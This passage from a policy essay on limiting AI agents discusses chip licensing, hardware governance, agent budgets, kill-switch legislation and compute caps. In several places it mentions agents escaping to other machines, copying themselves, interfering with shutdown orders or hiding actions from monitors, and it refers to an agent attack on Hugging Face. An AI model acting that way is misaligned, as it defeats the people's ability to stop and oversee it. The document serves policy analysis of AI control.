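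The guarantee processor could limit particular kinds of work. Each device would attach a signed receipt to its results, stating how many calculations went into them. If three devices contributed 2, 3 and 4 units of computing to training a model, the receipts would add up to 9, and the devices could refuse to continue past a limit of 10. The owner could also prove to an inspector that the total was below 10 without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

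Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. The owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to stop, but can't forge a new licence. Control Room works on the same principle, since its engines refuse requests when they can't get permission. But its permissions last seconds, while a chip's licence might last a week or more, so licences are much slower to stop an agent that has already started misbehaving.

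flexHEG would do more about an agent that copies itself. The devices could encrypt a model so that only approved devices could run it, and only with certain safeguards in place. A copy on any other machine would be unreadable. This would address the copying problem described earlier better than any budget could, provided that the model had never left such devices and nobody had broken their security.

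Even a perfect device could prove only what ran and how much computing it used, not whether it did harm, so Chandra and colleagues leave that judgement to an audit or a court-like process. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which may involve the same calculations whether someone intends to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

### Who holds the signing key

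Whoever holds the private key decides which chips run. If the town's residents voted to stop their agent but the key holder signed another licence, the agent would keep running. Petrie doesn't say which organisation should hold the key but thinks it probably shouldn't be a chip maker. A chip maker might approve licences to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. Chip makers could still deliver licences that a regulator had signed.

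Anyone who stole the key could write valid licences, including an agent that is good at breaking into computers. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three. If each key had an independent 5% chance of leaking in a given year, requiring two out of three signatures instead of one regulator's would reduce the chance that someone could forge licences from 5% to about 0.7%.

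The rule also affects who can stop the chips. If a chip's licence needs two signatures out of three, two regulators have to refuse to sign to stop the chip. If it needed all three, any one regulator could stop the chip, which would help in an emergency but would also let that regulator make demands by threatening to shut down everyone's computing. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind could be abused and suggest that several major states should have to approve any rule.

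Splitting the regulator's key doesn't protect against tampering with the firmware. Anyone with the key the chip maker uses to sign firmware could install a version that doesn't check for licences, and a dishonest employee could slip a hidden weakness into the official version.

### What exists in 2026

In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware update could add a licensing system to new chips, and to some already sold, within 12 months. Nvidia's documentation suggested that its H100 chip had the most important security features, including a check that the firmware is genuine and protection against reinstalling an older version. But in May 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* reported that current hardware had no licensing mechanisms.

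*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware-governance proposals, notes that the H100 chip already has counters for calculations, memory use and power. Engineers would still have to add circuitry or software that compares the counts with a licence. The survey also cites researchers who found no working prototypes of the on-chip mechanisms, so Chandra and colleagues seem too optimistic when they describe such hardware as already prototyping a way to enforce their scheme.

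By another estimate in the survey, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take four more years to spread widely enough. If they had begun in April 2026, the system would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie's firmware version might arrive sooner, but it would protect less against hardware tampering.

Chips already in use are a separate problem, because a firmware update can add licensing only to those with the right security features, and the owner has to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install the update or make it a condition of buying more chips. Neither would have much effect on someone who already has enough chips and wants to avoid the rules. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that this gap will last as long as the existing chips remain useful, and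 that people could combine old, unregistered chips with new ones to exceed a limit on training without the regulator knowing.

The gap is probably more serious for limits on running agents than for limits on training. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so an evader would have to gather many old ones or break the protection on many new ones. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer, so an agent that escaped to another machine might need only a handful of chips sold before licensing began.

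## Whether developers and governments will set limits and keep them

Chip licensing is probably years away, but a company can cap its agents' tokens, spending and running time today. Such caps make its product worse, because agents tend to succeed more often with larger budgets. If two companies sell similar coding agents and only one stops them at a million tokens, customers with hard problems have a reason to choose the other company's.

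### What competition does to a limit

Suppose both companies are considering raising their limits. For each of them, the higher limit adds a 0.5% yearly chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $5 million a year. But a company that would go bankrupt after paying $600 million expects to pay only $3 million of that. If its rival keeps the old limit, raising its own brings in $2 million of new business, which is less than the $3 million it expects to pay. If its rival has already raised the limit, keeping the old one would lose it $4 million of business, so it raises its limit too.

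These companies would both keep their limits if each trusted the other to do the same. Companies with less to lose would not. If each could pay only $200 million, its expected share of the damage would be $1 million, and it would raise its limit whatever its rival did. Trust would not change that, but a fine of more than $3 million a year would make the company keep its limit even if its rival did not.

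WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. These statements don't show that the companies would keep to limits themselves, because a company that meant to raise its own limits regardless would also want its rivals to hold back. Senator Bernie Sanders' office said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to act on such statements, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

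Later that month the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Audits could give each company some assurance that the others are keeping their limits on agents, but only if the audits cover those limits and the companies learn each other's results.

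### Caps that companies set to save money

Companies have a financial reason to cap agents' spending even without a law, because a runaway agent can run up a bill like the $47,000 one described earlier. Liability also gives them a reason to limit agents, at least to prevent damage they could afford to pay for.

A company that wants to control costs sets its cap a little above what ordinary work needs, but a cap meant to prevent a particular harm has to be below what that harm needs. One cap can do both only if every dangerous task needs more resources than any useful one.

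That condition probably holds for the supplier agent and long cyber attacks, since checking 20 addresses takes far fewer tokens than breaking into a network. It is unlikely to hold for a coding agent whose ordinary jobs cost up to $20, because the attack tasks that UK AISI's agents solved with large budgets cost only about $10 a run. A cap low enough to rule out those attacks would also stop some of the company's own work. The condition never holds for harms that take one short command.

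The incentive to save money is also weakest where the models are most capable. A provider that charges by the token earns more when its customers' agents use more tokens, although it may still offer caps to keep those customers. Developers testing a new model want to know what it can do with plenty of resources, as OpenAI did in July. A cost cap is therefore useful for stopping agents stuck in loops, but unless someone has checked it against dangerous tasks, it will be tight enough for safety only by luck.

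### The AI Kill Switch Act

Governments could require limits that companies wouldn't choose for themselves. Most of the American proposals deal with stopping AI systems, and the most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at market cloud prices.

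The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules. The rules would require a covered company to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system.

The bill is weaker on gradual shutdown. It only tells the department to consider requiring steps such as throttling a system, cutting its computing power, disabling single capabilities and moving work to a backup system. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), however, says that developers would have to be able to throttle their systems, and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists cutting a system's computing power among the required abilities. The steps would apply once there was evidence of a credible risk, and the bill sets no limit on what an agent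 may use before then.

The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident". Some covered incidents involve serious harm, such as unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Others require no harm, only that the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides an action from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill calls the last of these a "loss-of-control scenario", but an operator might end one in a minute, so it is closer to what Bouke calls a scope escape than to a loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's sense. The low threshold lets the department act early and gives it a great deal of discretion.

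The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, even though the attack helped to prompt it. The bill counts only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released. One could argue that the test ended when the agents reached somebody else's servers, since the bill describes red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill also covers a company only for technology it makes available to others, which may exclude an unreleased model. The department could widen the definition of a covered company in its yearly update of the rules, but the bill doesn't give it the same power over the definition of an incident.

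Another weakness is that an emergency order can stop an agent only if the department learns of the incident while the agent is still running, and a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, so its report would have been due on 3 August, three weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI disclosed the attack much sooner than that.

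The fines are large enough to matter to smaller covered companies. Breaking the rules could cost up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, which is more than a company at the revenue threshold earns from the system. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a legal minimum could make companies less careful. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's requirements and stop competing to exceed them. That would be a loss if companies were competing on safety. In the example of the two coding companies, competition leads them to raise their limits, and a legal minimum would help. Thierer's warning applies better to shutdown mechanisms, because customers can see the value of being able to stop their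 own agents and might pay for a better way to do it.

### What other measures require

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler rule in the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill in September and that Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

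Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further that month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence or have dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply to systems whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Of these measures, the pause comes closest to a resource ceiling, but it limits the computation used to train a model, not the resources a finished agent may use.

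Two other American proposals deal with oversight. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced on 9 September, would have a federal standards body develop ways to find, track and control agents.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act says that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The law classes uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure as high-risk, so this duty would probably not cover the supplier agent.

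| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it covers | Means of stopping | Resource ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, in committee | Companies with large commercial systems | Required | None |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senate bill, fast-track attempt blocked | Sellers of advanced models | Required | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bills in both chambers, in committee | Developers of advanced AI | Development pause and ban | Temporary, on training only |
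| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Large AI developers | Government may suspend development | None |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Six companies | Mainly audits | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but high-risk duties don't apply yet | High-risk systems | Required where appropriate | None |

None of the American measures is binding yet, and no measure in the table sets a budget for a running agent. Limits of that kind appear instead as recommendations, such as Reid and colleagues' caps on sub-agents.

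Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends on 3 January. After that he will be in a stronger position, as a leader of a Democratic majority, but he would have to reintroduce the bill. Trump may also veto it. He promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost the midterm elections, as Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

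The Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AI safety has Republican supporters, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

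Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, but Congress could stop them. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

### A ceiling on everyone's computing

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, proposes a different kind of ceiling in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Under his proposal, no developer could use more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train a model, and nobody could run an AI system at more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. The training cap is meant to keep developers from making a system that nobody could control. The operating cap would limit how fast a finished system can think and how many copies of it can work at once.

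Aguirre chose to limit computing because governments can measure it and because advanced chips, which few companies make, are easier to track than software or ideas. He would start by pausing training runs above the cap in the United States. Developers would register large runs, and chip makers would build the kind of licence described earlier into their chips. The United States would press other countries to do the same, and could lift its own pause if they refused. Like the companies in the first example, each country would be more willing to accept the limit if it could see that others were keeping it.

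The training thresholds in these proposals are easier to compare in dollars. The next table converts them, on the assumption that an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour and does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

| Threshold | Training operations | Cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | $14 million |
| Coverage under the AI Kill Switch Act | about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $100 million |
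| Aguirre's cap | 10<sup>27</sup> | $1.4 billion |

If a threshold is set in dollars, the amount of computing it allows changes with prices. If the price of renting a chip halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before the AI Kill Switch Act applied. A threshold set in operations avoids this problem, but it still weakens as developers learn to do more with the same computing.

An H100 chip can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the operating cap equals about 100,000 of them running at full speed. That is also a thousand times Trazzi and Yampolskiy's human-level cap, so Aguirre would allow a system closer to a large organisation than to one person.

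Landes reports that American voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres in November, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These measures affect where companies build, but they don't cap the computing any AI system can use, because a developer can build elsewhere.

### Which limit bears on catastrophe

Aguirre's operating cap would hardly affect a single agent. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token does about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token. At the cap, it could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million agents writing 50 tokens a second each. The supplier agent's whole budget of 100,000 tokens equals two thousandths of a second of output at the cap.

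The cap would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face either. If the 1,200 agents on the message board had used such a model at that speed, they would have needed about 0.1% of the permitted computing. Even if rereading long histories had multiplied that by 100, they would have stayed well below the cap.

A budget for one agent and a ceiling on the computing anyone may use to run AI therefore protect against different things. The budget can contain a runaway loop or cut short a long attack, but it doesn't limit how many agents an operator may start. The ceiling would matter if a system tried to run millions of copies of itself or improve itself very quickly. That leaves a large gap, because an operator could run many agents without reaching the ceiling. The operator could partly close this gap by capping the total computing that all agents in a project may use.

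Of all these limits, the training cap addresses catastrophic risk most directly, because it can prevent a dangerous model from being built, without relying on anyone to notice misbehaviour or stop an agent in time. But it works only if dangerous abilities require more computing than the cap allows, and nobody knows how much they require. The cap could therefore allow some dangerous models and block some harmless ones. Aguirre's number is a judgement, and a government would need to revise it as evidence came in.

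### What a general cap would cost

A general cap would also prevent useful work. A model that exceeded 10<sup>27</sup> operations might find medicines that smaller models miss. Aguirre replies that people could get most of the benefits from AI tools that are less general or less autonomous, which he would regulate more lightly. That is plausible for narrow scientific models, which often need less computing. But the cap applies regardless of a model's purpose, so it would also stop a harmless scientific model that exceeded it. A government could grant exceptions, but it would then have to make the safety judgements that a simple number was meant to avoid.

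The rules wouldn't apply to everyone. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and it doesn't cover developers that spend less than $100 million on computing. A developer that has published a model for download can stop its own service but not the copies on other people's machines. Other countries might not take part. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the United States seek international agreements and use export controls against those countries.

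Supporters can answer that a rule can be worthwhile without reaching everyone. Training the most capable models takes so many chips that few organisations can do it, and a government can watch those few. The rule would delay the most dangerous systems even if it missed smaller ones. But the delay would be temporary. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, a model that costs $1.4 billion to train today would cost about $50 million in three years, and many more organisations could afford it.

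### When a service stops

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a government order requiring a developer to stop a model may disrupt companies that depend on it. Giella describes disruptions in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. These give some idea of how many people an interruption can affect, although an AI kill switch did not cause them.

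Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a small company selling the kind of prescription software Paul asked about would fall below the revenue threshold and wouldn't need a switch of its own. But if the software relied on a large developer's model, an order to that developer could still stop it.

Under the bill, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, and a company that received an order would have to warn affected users where practicable. An order must be proportionate, so it might suspend one dangerous account and leave a hospital's access in place. But a developer can't prepare a hospital to work without its model, so the hospital needs its own fallback, such as an older model or a manual procedure, and needs to practise using it. Requiring critical services to do this would also make officials less reluctant to order a shutdown.

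### Who should be able to say stop

Whoever can halt the most capable AI systems has power over every business that uses them. Kennedy would leave the decision to the companies, which understand their systems best but lose money while those systems are off. A company whose systems bring in $500 million a year would lose about $1.4 million in revenue for each day of shutdown. OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to stop an agent in training, even though no customers were relying on it.

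Lieu and Moran would let the secretary of homeland security decide whether to order a shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order, and officials would then verify that it had. Thierer thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse such a power than to stop an emergency with it. A secretary could, for instance, call a minor fault a loss-of-control scenario to punish a company that had criticised the government.

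The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The secretary would also have to report to Congress. These are real checks, but they work slowly, and the bill sets no expiry date for an order.

Setting a ceiling and ordering an emergency stop probably call for different arrangements. A ceiling rarely changes, so several bodies can take their time over it, and raising it could require all of them to agree. An emergency stop has to be quick, so one official should be able to order it. To limit abuse, the order could expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it. The court would then have to rule on a technical question in that time, and if it wrongly let the order lapse, a dangerous system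 could start running again.
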